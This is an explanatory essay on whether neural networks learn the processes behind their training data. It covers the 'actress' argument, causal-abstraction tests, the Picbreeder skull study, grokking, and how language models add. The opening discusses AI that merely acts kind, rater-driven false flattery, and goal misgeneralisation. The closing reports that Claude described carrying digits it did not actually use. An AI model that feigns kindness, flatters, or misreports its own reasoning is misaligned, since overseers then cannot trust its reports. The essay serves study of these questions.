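Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the worry with a comparison in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An excellent actress learns to predict each drunk in a particular bar without becoming drunk herself. If someone kept adjusting her brain to improve her predictions, the adjustments wouldn't make her drunk either, because a drunk actress might confuse two of the people and predict both of them worse. They conclude that a model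 trained to predict kind people would not become kind, however moving its words were.

People often predict someone else's anger by letting themselves feel a little angry. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* explains that this works because human brains are alike, so one can be used to model another. A network starts out nothing like a person and has to learn to predict many different people, so Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect it to predict them this way. They also argue that reasoning about an uncertain event usually involves considering several possibilities at once, which a simulation of one person's thoughts would not do.

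The dialogue *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* used an earlier version of the comparison, with an alien actress. A commenter objected that it assumes, without evidence, a second agent inside the model, with goals different from those of the characters it plays. A network that only predicts text might have nothing corresponding to an actress's life outside the theatre.

Zack Davis (2024) challenges the comparison differently in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, another dialogue between Simplicia and Doomimir. Simplicia asks why the same reasoning wouldn't show that a network can predict the answers to clock arithmetic without doing clock arithmetic. That conclusion would be false, because researchers have found working algorithms for clock arithmetic inside small networks trained on it. Doomimir answers that predicting drunks requires knowing what they know in addition to everything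 else, and that being drunk would get in the way. With arithmetic, he says, "there's nothing besides the knowledge to not implement."

Doomimir's distinction seems right but incomplete. A network can get new sums right only by computing the same function as the process behind them, though its steps may be quite different. The actress also computes a function, which is what Alice would say after five drinks. She lacks the alcohol and its effects on her own judgement, but these aren't part of the function. So the disagreement is about whether kindness is more like addition, which a network must compute to get new sums right, or more like drunkenness, which the actress can imitate while sober.

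Simplicia thinks safety is like addition in this respect. People need an AI that computes what a kind person would do, and it needn't really be kind, just as an actress playing a drunk needn't be drunk as long as she stays in character. Doomimir replies that, unlike arithmetic, kindness has no single correct solution. Many functions agree with kind behaviour in training and differ from it elsewhere, and a powerful system will find the places where they differ. A system can fail this way without a hidden motive, as the networks that Liu and colleagues trained did when they gave the right states for familiar sequences but failed on longer ones.

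Simplicia has evidence that messy tasks can have more stable solutions than Doomimir expects. Two programs that turned words into lists of numbers, written separately and trained on different text, produced lists that looked unrelated. But when researchers described each word by its similarity to a shared set of other words, the descriptions from the two programs were very similar. Networks can also learn to read handwritten digits from training data with twenty random labels for every correct one, so mistakes by the people who rate a model's answers might do only limited harm. But Doomimir is concerned about systematic mistakes. If raters consistently prefer a pleasant falsehood, training on more of their ratings will teach the model to tell it.

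They also discuss a program that learned to collect a coin at the right end of a video game level. When researchers moved the coin, the program still went right. Simplicia points out that this was easy to understand afterwards, and that moving the coin in a few per cent of the training games was enough to prevent it. Doomimir asks whether she could have predicted the failure, which she would have to do with a system powerful enough to cause a disaster the first time it fails.

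Doomimir finally argues that a model of a kind person inside an AI need not control the AI, any more than a worker's beliefs about what the boss wants control the worker. Simplicia answers that this assumes an agent that has a model, whereas with a language model "The model is the model." Doomimir says this is true only for now, because further training rewards systems for getting results and so favours ones that pursue goals. But that argument is about later training, and the actress example was supposed to show something about prediction alone.

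Simplicia also asks what testable prediction the comparison makes. Doomimir says there may be no safe test, because a con man who repays a five-dollar loan may only be hoping for a larger one. A reviewer who returned to the dialogue after the release of Claude Opus 4.5 found that Claude was no longer preachy and condescending, the faults Simplicia had complained about, but that the comparison still gave no way to tell whether the model was being nice or acting nice.

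## How to tell which algorithm a network runs

Addition is easier to test than kindness because people agree on the steps of adding. To tell whether a network carries digits like the child or rounds up like the shopkeeper, researchers have to find these steps inside it and show that its answers depend on them.

### Reading a quantity from a network

Researchers often start with a probe, a small model trained to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. To look for the carry in a network that adds, they would run the network on several thousand sums and record the list of numbers that one layer produces for each. They would label each list by whether the sum carries, train the probe on most of the lists and test it on the rest. If the probe is nearly always right, the layer contains enough information to work out the carry.

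But the probe may be computing the carry itself. Suppose the layer only stores the digits of the two numbers. A probe that adds the two units digits and checks whether the total is more than 9 will detect every carry, although the network has computed none. To limit how much a probe can calculate, many researchers allow only linear probes, which compare a weighted sum of the layer's values with a threshold. But the probe that adds the digits is linear, so this restriction doesn't exclude it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers proposed several ways of weighing a probe's accuracy against its complexity but never agreed on one.

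Even if the network did compute the quantity, it may not use it. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine copying a language model and adding one neuron, whose value is −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. A probe could read the subject's gender perfectly from this neuron, but because the neuron has no outgoing connections, the copy would give the same outputs as the original for every text.

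### Swapping a partial result

An intervention tests whether a network uses a quantity. Researchers change some of the network's activity partway through a run and see whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts. They can delete the activity, which is like blocking the carry in the cash register, or replace it with activity from a run on another input. Replacing it is usually more informative because the hypothesis then predicts a particular new answer.

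Suppose a network adds three numbers, and we hypothesize that it computes (a + b) + c. We run it on 2, 3 and 4, then on 1, 6 and 2. The answer is 9 both times, but a + b is 5 in the first run and 7 in the second. We then repeat the first run, but replace the 5 with the 7 from the second run. If the hypothesis is right, the network will answer 7 + 4 = 11. If it computes a + (b + c) instead, its partial sum is 7 in the first run and 8 in the second, and swapping that gives 2 + 8 = 10. A network that looked up its answers would have no partial sum to swap.

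Causal abstraction makes this precise. The definition, which Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern published in 2019, requires a map τ that translates states of the network into values of the algorithm's variables. It also pairs each intervention i on the network with an intervention ω(i) on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if every allowed intervention satisfies

τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

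In other words, intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating and then intervening on the algorithm.

For example, a network might have two hidden units, h₁ = a + b and h₂ = c, and output h₁ + h₂. The map translates h₁ as the partial sum. If we set h₁ to 7 in the first run, where c is 4, the network outputs 11. The map translates this change into setting the partial sum to 7, and the algorithm then also outputs 11. The network and the algorithm agree for every possible swap, so (a + b) + c is an abstraction of this network. The algorithm a + (b + c) is not an abstraction of it, because the hidden units don't determine b + c. The hidden units are 5 and 4 both for the inputs 2, 3 and 4 and for the inputs 1, 4 and 4, but b + c is 7 in the first case and 8 in the second.

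Real networks often spread a quantity over many units, so researchers look for new coordinates for a layer in which one or a few coordinates hold the partial sum. The new coordinates keep all the information in the layer's activity. Researchers convert the activity to these coordinates, make the swap, convert it back and run the rest of the network. A common method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the coordinates by gradient descent until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts. The score is the share of new swaps that produce the predicted output.

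This is a powerful way to search, but it favours any coordinates that produce the predicted outputs, whether or not the network normally works that way.

### Maps that can match almost anything

In a 2025 paper, Sutter and colleagues proved that if the change of coordinates can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm that solves a task counts as an abstraction of almost any network that solves it. The proof covers swaps like those above, where the new value comes from a run on another input. It assumes that all possible inputs can be put in a list, even an endless one, which is true of texts. It also assumes that different inputs produce different states in every layer, that each layer has some state leading to each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

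These assumptions are fairly mild, and they suggest why the result holds. If every input produces a different state, the state identifies the input. A complicated enough map can then run the algorithm itself to find the answer after a swap, and pick a state that makes the network output that answer.

The experiments went further than the theorem because they included networks that couldn't do the task. A typical sentence introduced Juana and Kristi, stated that Kristi gave something away, and stopped just before the recipient's name. The algorithm first determined the order of the names and then chose the recipient. With a non-linear map, every swap gave the right result in untrained language models with random weights. A model with 410 million weights began to manage the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, but its match with the algorithm under a non-linear map was nearly perfect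 throughout training. Under a linear map, which can rotate or stretch the coordinates but not bend them, the match improved roughly as the model did.

On another task, a small network had to judge whether two pairs of items were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. Linear maps worked much worse in its third layer than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network made the comparisons. With non-linear maps, this difference disappeared.

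One sensible reply is to require the map to work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues found that a map worked on new sentences when the names in them had appeared in its training, but failed when they had not. The new inputs must therefore differ from the training inputs in a way that would expose memorising.

Another reply is to allow only linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends this when there is reason to think the network stores the relevant quantities linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support, reporting that nobody had yet found a large pretrained language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences do. But researchers who search only for linear variables will miss any non-linear ones.

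### A carry that the network doesn't need

Linear maps can mislead too. A second network might add three numbers using hidden units h₁ = a + b + c and h₂ = a + b − c. Its output is h₁, so deleting h₂ never changes the answer, and the network seems to add all three numbers in one step.

But half of h₁ + h₂ is a + b, and half of h₁ − h₂ is c, so we can use these as new coordinates. For inputs 2, 3 and 4, the units are 9 and 1, and the coordinates are 5 and 4. For 1, 6 and 2, the units are 9 and 5, and the coordinates are 7 and 2. If we change the first coordinate in the first run from 5 to 7 and convert back, the units become 11 and 3. The network then outputs 11, as we would expect if it computed (a + b) + c. Since h₁ was 9 in both runs, the whole effect came from the difference in h₂, which the network doesn't use.

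Whether this is a mistake depends partly on what the explanation is for. The two networks' hidden layers contain the same information in different coordinates, and the swap controls the answer. Makelov and colleagues described similar cases as illusions, and Wu and colleagues replied that such an explanation could still be useful for predicting and manipulating the network. That is fair, but it would be odd to say the second network needs a + b as an intermediate step.

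*Parasite Features* describes a general version of the problem. When one direction in a layer's activity distinguishes the inputs and an unrelated direction changes the output, a linear map can join them so that swapping values along the first direction moves the activity along the second. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature. In one language model, they found a map that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, a rule that English doesn't have.

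Their more worrying example was a carry in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta that gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. Adding 27 and 64 requires a carry, and adding 18 and 11 doesn't. Replacing the carry information in the first sum with that from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81. Such swaps worked reliably only after the researchers went beyond rotating the coordinates and added a linear adjustment to just two of them. They then deleted both coordinates, and accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. If the model had depended on a carry stored there, it should have failed on many of the sums that need one. The researchers could also link the carry information to changes in the answer other than 10, which no ordinary carrying procedure would produce.

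The deletion test isn't conclusive, because other parts of a model sometimes compensate for a missing part. The experiment also doesn't rule out a genuine carry elsewhere in Llama. But it does show that a successful swap is weak evidence on its own, even with a linear map, so researchers should also check what happens when they delete the thing they claim to have found.

### How many explanations fit

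Several incompatible explanations may also pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search systematically for possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed whether exactly one of its two inputs was 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output yes if either holds.

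The researchers first found 85 parts of the network that could each do the whole task with everything else removed. They then asked which logical step each unit in these parts might be computing, and found an average of 536 consistent interpretations per part. Next they started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where every swap gave the result expected from the algorithm. They found 159, with at least one for each algorithm.

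One unit can have more than one interpretation. Suppose a unit gives 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. If we count any value above 0.5 as "yes", the unit computes "or". If we count only values above 1.5, it computes "and".

Méloux and colleagues found that the problem grew with the size of the network. When they widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several rules at once reduced the number of interpretations, at least up to four rules. This gives some hope for language models, which do many things with the same weights, but they are also vastly larger than these networks, and nobody can list all their possible explanations. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that could each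 do the work of those layers.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation of it. Physicists similarly have two formulations of classical mechanics, due to Lagrange and Hamilton, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Uniqueness matters more to someone asking whether the network has recovered the process behind its data, since one explanation may match that process and another may not.

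Choosing the simplest explanation might not help, because it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different algorithm just because it uses one more unit. A stricter test would require an explanation to account for the whole network, including why the parts it leaves out don't matter. Later work often assumes that there is no unique answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that more than one map can connect a network to an algorithm, and *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself establish where in the network each variable is.

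### Judging by behaviour, or by what a network learns next

Some researchers avoid these problems by judging a network only on its behaviour. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, a short paper for a cognitive neuroscience conference, calls this the standard approach in research on whether networks can combine familiar parts in new ways. On this view, a network's inputs and outputs determine which algorithm it runs, as long as they include inputs it wasn't trained on. Its outputs on those inputs rule out many algorithms. For example, a network that gave correct sines far beyond 90 degrees could not be interpolating in a table that stops at 90.

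Morrison rejects the view because it can't distinguish between algorithms that give the same output for every input. For example, doubling a number and then adding 2 always gives the same answer as adding 1 and then doubling. The child's and the shopkeeper's methods of adding are another such pair.

Morrison proposes testing how quickly the network learns a new rule. Suppose it has learned to turn 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. If it computes 2x + 2, it can get to 4x + 2 by changing one number, but 4x + 4 takes two changes. If it computes 2(x + 1), one change gives 4(x + 1), which is 4x + 4, but 4x + 2 takes two. If it has memorised the answers, it must change all four in either case. Morrison trained two networks of the same design on the original task, starting from different random weights. One then learned 4x + 4 and similar rules faster, while the other learned 4x + 2 and rules like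 it faster. By this test, the same training data had produced two different algorithms.

The proposal implies that the algorithm a network runs depends partly on the procedure used to train it further, which is strange if nobody will train it again. Morrison accepts this and argues that it is less objectionable than it looks. Someone who doesn't accept the definition can still treat how a network changes when adjusted as a clue to how it is organised.

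### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used this clue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* to compare two networks that draw the same picture. Each network takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position and its distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network at every position produces the whole picture, so the picture shows the network's output for every input on the grid. Colouring each position by the output of one unit inside the network similarly gives a picture of what that unit computes.

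The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents. The program then altered or combined the parents' networks to make the next 15, sometimes adding new units or connections. People could publish a picture for others to continue from, and there was no target. In one line of descent, left-right symmetry appeared early, followed by something like a face, and only later by a skull.

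To make the second network, the researchers rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing its calculation. They then replaced its weights with random ones and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. Training ran for 100,000 steps on every pixel of a 256 × 256 image. The trained network's image looks identical to the original.

Kumar and colleagues compare the evolved network to a human brain and the trained one to a language model that imitates it. The analogy is loose, but the experiment is unusually well suited to testing whether a network learns the process behind its training data. The evolved network is that process, and researchers can inspect every step of it. The trained network saw the correct output for every pixel, and it could represent the original calculation because the researchers derived its design from that calculation. If complete data and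 a suitable design were enough for training to recover the process, this network should have recovered it.

The trained network works differently from the evolved one. In the evolved network, symmetric patterns appear in the early layers and persist through the later ones, and separate units correspond to the outline of the skull and to features such as the eyes and mouth. It uses only 24 distinct patterns in total. The trained network's units show an irregular patchwork, and the two halves of the face don't become symmetric until the output layer.

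The researchers then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opened the skull's mouth and another made it wink. Most changes preserved the skull's symmetry, and even the wink left the rest of the face intact. In the trained network, changing single weights smeared and distorted the picture, almost always breaking the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation fractured, because it handles the two sides of the face separately, and entangled, because features that should be independent change together.

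They found the same contrast in two other Picbreeder images. Changing a weight in the evolved butterfly network altered both wings together, while changing one in the trained version often broke the symmetry. One weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem without changing the fruit, but in the trained version, weights that changed the apple's size also changed its stem.

To check whether the trained network was just as orderly in some other set of coordinates, the researchers changed groups of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The difference between the two networks remained. Re-expressing the activity in the directions along which it varied most made the trained network look only slightly tidier, and training with a more common type of unit didn't remove the disorder either. The published examples of weight changes were chosen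 to show both networks at their best, but the researchers also released the full set.

### What one picture can show

The skull shows that a network can reproduce all of a process's outputs without recovering the process. It is much weaker evidence about how often training fails to recover one. The network was trained on all 65,536 pixels and never had to draw anything new, so it gained nothing from learning that faces are symmetric. A language model, however, constantly meets new text during training, and a general rule lowers its loss. Kumar and colleagues think a network that had to draw two, eight or trillions of skulls might discover the symmetry, but it might also just accumulate more patchwork.

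The comparison of weight changes also favours the evolved network. Picbreeder's visitors chose among altered versions of earlier networks, so networks that produced interesting pictures when altered were more likely to have descendants. Gradient descent applied no such pressure. The difference may come from having a fixed target rather than from gradient descent itself. When an earlier study used Picbreeder's evolutionary method to reproduce particular images without human selection, the resulting networks were much more bloated.

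Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have similar problems. When they asked GPT-3 to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it answered 9 each time. When they asked it to add 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 each time. GPT-4 got both right. Its training may have merged two ways of counting into one, or it may have improved both and left them separate, and the correct answers fit either explanation.

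Some critics have suggested the tangle might be useful in a way nobody understands yet. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 316*, Kenneth Stanley, one of the paper's four authors, calls this implausible because keeping separate things separate has so many advantages in engineering and in evolution. He is arguing by analogy, but he has since helped test one of the supposed advantages.

Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, retrained the skull networks 30 times to open the mouth in small steps and then close it again, using only the part of the picture around the mouth. The evolved network kept the rest of the face intact, while the face drawn by the conventionally trained network gradually fell apart. The advantage disappeared when the new target was an X painted on one side of the skull, which doesn't fit the evolved network's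 structure. Adding spare units to the evolved network made it forget more.

The V-shaped function |x| is a simpler case that helps explain the result. It equals max(0, x) + max(0, −x), so one can build a network by hand in which a single weight in a later layer sets the slope on both sides. Retraining this network on positive numbers alone can also change the slope correctly for negative numbers. A network that has learned the two sides separately has no such weight. Even the network built by hand lost some accuracy when Lehman and Stanley changed the slope in one large jump, because gradient descent altered other weights as well.

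Gradient descent can produce well-organised networks. Lehman and Stanley reduced forgetting by training new networks to copy the evolved networks' internal organisation as well as their outputs, and *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) proposes adding a penalty that encourages regular internal patterns. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) argues that transformers can learn to track the independent parts of a process separately. With three independent parts of three states each, a joint representation needs 27 dimensions and a separate one needs 6. A network with few dimensions available would benefit from representing the parts separately, whereas the skull network had a fixed number of units and lost nothing by using them all.

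## What networks do when they add

Researchers understand how networks add better than they understand how networks do any other task. The work began with small networks and clock arithmetic, in which three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13 and 13 − 12 = 1. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, and any other whole number can replace the 12.

### From memorising to calculating

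In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. Every number was a separate, arbitrary symbol. The symbols themselves didn't show that 12 comes after 11 or that both have two digits, so the networks had to work out from the entries they saw how the symbols were related.

The most dramatic example was a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of that half right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, its answers hardly improved until about step 100,000 and became nearly perfect only after almost a million. Power and colleagues named this delayed jump grokking. Anyone who tested the network after 10,000 steps would have concluded, probably correctly, that it had learned a lookup table.

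Long delays were typical when the training set was barely large enough for the networks to generalise. With more examples, accuracy on training entries and unseen entries rose together. The networks never generalised on some operations. When the rule was x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorised their examples and learned nothing that helped with the rest, even when they had seen 95% of the table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. A full table of answers would take only about 87,000 bits (12,769 × log₂ 113). The network has more than 200,000 weights, so it could hold the table even if each weight stored only half a bit. Size rules out a complete table in a language model but not here,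 so the researchers had to examine the mechanism.

### Adding angles

They found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. It does this in three steps, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency:

1. Turn a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which are the coordinates of a point on the circle, and do the same for b.
2. Combine the two points using the identities
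cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

For example, 60 + 70 is 130, which is 17 modulo 113. With k = 14, the number 60 is at 156.1 degrees and 70 is at 242.1 degrees. These add up to 398.2 degrees, a full turn plus 38.2 degrees, which is the position of 17. An ordinary program would first compute 130 and then subtract 113. The network doesn't need to compute 130, because 130 and 17 are the same point on its circle.

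A single circle barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At this frequency, 25 is only 3.2 degrees from 17, so it scores 0.998, compared with 1 for 17. The network therefore uses five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, 17 scores 5 and 25 scores only about 1.4, because the other circles put 25 farther from 17.

The evidence for this algorithm is unusually good. A sum of these five cosine scores accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss sharply, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The apparent carry in Llama, by contrast, failed this kind of deletion test.

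Nanda and colleagues also used the five frequencies to follow the network through training. For roughly the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its examples and did not use the frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes it depended on them increasingly, even for sums it had already memorised, but it still did badly on new ones. The memorised answers faded and the accuracy on new sums jumped only after this gradual change inside the network.

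This bears on the claim that training favours simple functions. The researchers used weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step and so favours solutions that need smaller weights. In their experiments, networks trained without weight decay or some similar pressure never generalised. Power and colleagues trained a network on division without weight decay, and it did generalise, but it took almost a million steps. At least in these tasks, then, much of the tendency to learn a general rule came from a penalty that people had added.

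### A second way to do the same sum

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small change in a network's design can produce a different algorithm. They trained networks to add modulo 59. Ordinary one-layer transformers learned the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Networks with attention fixed to give every token the same weight learned a different method, called the Pizza.

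Both methods can find 10 + 3 on a twelve-hour clock. Each number gets an angle of 30 degrees per hour, so 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1). The Clock puts these into the identities:

0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866
−0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.866, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, so the answer is 1.

The Pizza averages the two points instead, which gives (0.25, 0.067). This midpoint is well inside the circle, at an angle of 15 degrees. Every pair of numbers that adds to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the centre, either at 15 degrees or on the opposite side at 195. For example, the midpoint of 5 and 8 is at 195 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees in both cases, since 390 is a full turn plus 30. A network can double an angle approximately with absolute values:

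|0.25| − |0.067| = 0.183
(|0.25 + 0.067| − |0.25 − 0.067|) / √2 = 0.095

The point (0.183, 0.095) is at 27 degrees. The nearest hour is at 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1.

The Clock method has to multiply a quantity from one input by one from the other, which attention can do. The Pizza method needs only averages and absolute values, which simple units can easily compute. When Zhong and colleagues gradually changed how much a network could use attention, they saw a fairly sharp switch from one method to the other. Networks near the switching point may combine the two.

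A Pizza network can be recognised by its lower confidence when the two inputs are nearly opposite each other on the circle. A Clock network's confidence doesn't depend on how far apart they are. The midpoint of two opposite numbers is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. On a clock face, 1 and 7, 2 and 8, and 3 and 9 all share this midpoint, although their sums differ. One Pizza network got only 33% of sums right when it was cut down to a single circle, but 91% with three circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

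Neither method was typical. About a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly arranged the numbers in circles, and between 6% and 12% of networks with two to four layers did. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under the exact theorem, a number below 91 can be identified from its remainders on division by 7 and by 13. If the remainder on division by 7 is 3, the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If the remainder on division by 13 is 10, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists. In McCracken and colleagues' account, each unit responds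 to a family of possible answers, spaced around the circle in roughly this way, and the network outputs the answer where the families overlap. The number of frequencies that networks learned grew only with the logarithm of the modulus, as this account predicts.

Whether Clock and Pizza networks use one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the description includes. Both narrow down the answer using overlapping families of possible answers, but they combine their inputs differently. A loose enough description would make any two methods of adding count as the same algorithm. The level of detail also affects whether a network counts as matching the process behind its data.

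What researchers find also depends on how they look for an algorithm. Power and colleagues had pointed out that multiplication modulo a prime number can be turned into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. To multiply 6 by 5, write them as 3³ and 3⁵, add the exponents to get 8, and subtract 6 because the powers repeat every six steps. The result is 3², or 2, which is also the remainder when 30 is divided by 7. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on modular multiplication uses this method. When the numbers are arranged by exponent, the waves are as clear as they are for addition. Earlier analyses had looked for waves with the numbers in their usual order, and had suggested a messier method unlike the one for addition.

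### Partial rules in language models

These small networks never received numbers as digits, so they could hardly have learned to add in columns. Language models train on ordinary written numbers and a lot of text explaining how to add them.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four language models do arithmetic: Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They gave the models bare problems such as "226 − 68 =", covering all four arithmetic operations. To see which components the answer depended on, they replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem. A few attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention, copied the numbers and the operation to the last token. In Llama3-8B, the feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then built up the answer there.

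About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5% of the layer, were enough to get most problems right. Many of these neurons followed heuristics, or partial rules. One neuron was most active for subtractions whose result was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even, when the result had a particular remainder, or when the two numbers were the same.

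A network can combine a few weak rules to reach an exact answer, without any single neuron computing it. Suppose that, for 226 − 68, one neuron makes results from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for results from 140 to 165, and a third for results ending in 8. The only number that all three make more likely is 158, the correct answer.

Nikankin and colleagues assigned 91% of the important neurons to at least one type of rule. When they switched off one type at a time, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems that the rule applied to, and by less on other problems. Switching off 25 neurons per layer, chosen to suit each problem, brought Pythia's accuracy close to zero. When Llama3-8B got a problem wrong, the neurons whose rules matched the problem gave the right answer less total support than when it got one right, even though there were slightly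 more of them.

The paper reports that the circuit accounts for 96% of the model's performance. This figure measures how strongly the circuit favours the correct answer, and only on problems that the model already got right. It applies to a circuit made of whole feed-forward layers and attention heads, not to the rules that the researchers assigned to single neurons. The experiments in which they switched neurons off are better evidence for those rules.

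Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many stages of its training, so Nikankin and colleagues could check whether it had first used some other method, and they found no sign that it had. The model already relied on heuristics at the earliest stage when it was good at arithmetic, and it gradually added more. They did not see the sudden switch from a table to a general rule that Nanda and colleagues had seen.

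### Numbers on a helix

Three months later, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) reported what looks like the opposite result in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of them right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B got 98.0%.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix. A line records the number's size, and four circles record where it falls in cycles of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Nine quantities describe such a point, one for the line and two for each circle. When the researchers replaced GPT-J's real activity with these nine quantities, the replacement preserved 86% of the activity's effect on the answer. Using the nine directions in which the activity varied most preserved only 73%.

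They propose that the models then add by the Clock method, which sums the two numbers' angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, the angles are as follows.

| Length of cycle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Gap between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | 72° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | 36° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 3.6° |

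On the cycle of 100, 342 degrees is the position of 95, but neighbouring numbers are so close together that an error of 10 degrees would move the answer by almost three. On the cycle of 10, 180 degrees is the position of 5, and the same error would make no difference, but this cycle can't distinguish 95 from 85. Together, the two cycles give both the size of the answer and its last digit. The network doesn't need to carry, because adding the 6 and the 9 just goes past a full turn on the cycle of 10, and on the cycle of 100 it adds the two numbers whole.

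Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this process through GPT-J's layers. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' helices to the last token. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the total, and later layers turn it into an answer. But the researchers couldn't find the most important step, where the model combines the two helices into one. They suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities as the small networks. Other methods exist, such as the Pizza, and they accept that the Clock may be one of several methods working together, especially in Llama, where the total's helix had less influence on the answer.

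They also asked why a model would use circles when it could add along a line. They tentatively suggest that GPT-J's linear representation of a number is too noisy for exact sums. People prefer written digits to a slide rule for a similar reason.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. They published the result as *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. They used a separate, more readable network to break the model's activity into features, which are patterns that respond to a recognisable property of the text. They then traced which features contributed to the answer.

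The model works out 36 + 59 along two paths at once. On one path, features for "a number near 36" and "a number near 60" lead to a feature for totals near 92. On the other, a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 leads to a feature for totals ending in 5. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The first path's estimate can be off by a few units and the answer will still be right, but an error of more than 5 would make the answer wrong by 10.

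The researchers call the features in the middle of each path "lookup-table features". The one for 6 and 9 corresponds to an entry in the table of one-digit sums, which most people also know by heart. The one for numbers near 36 and 60 is an entry in a much coarser table.

Lindsey and colleagues then asked Claude how it had got its answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. When they traced the sum again with this longer prompt, they found the same features as before and no carrying. They suggest that the model learned to explain sums from the explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums through a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method. So the model can describe the school method without using it, and anyone relying on its explanation would be wrong about how it adds.

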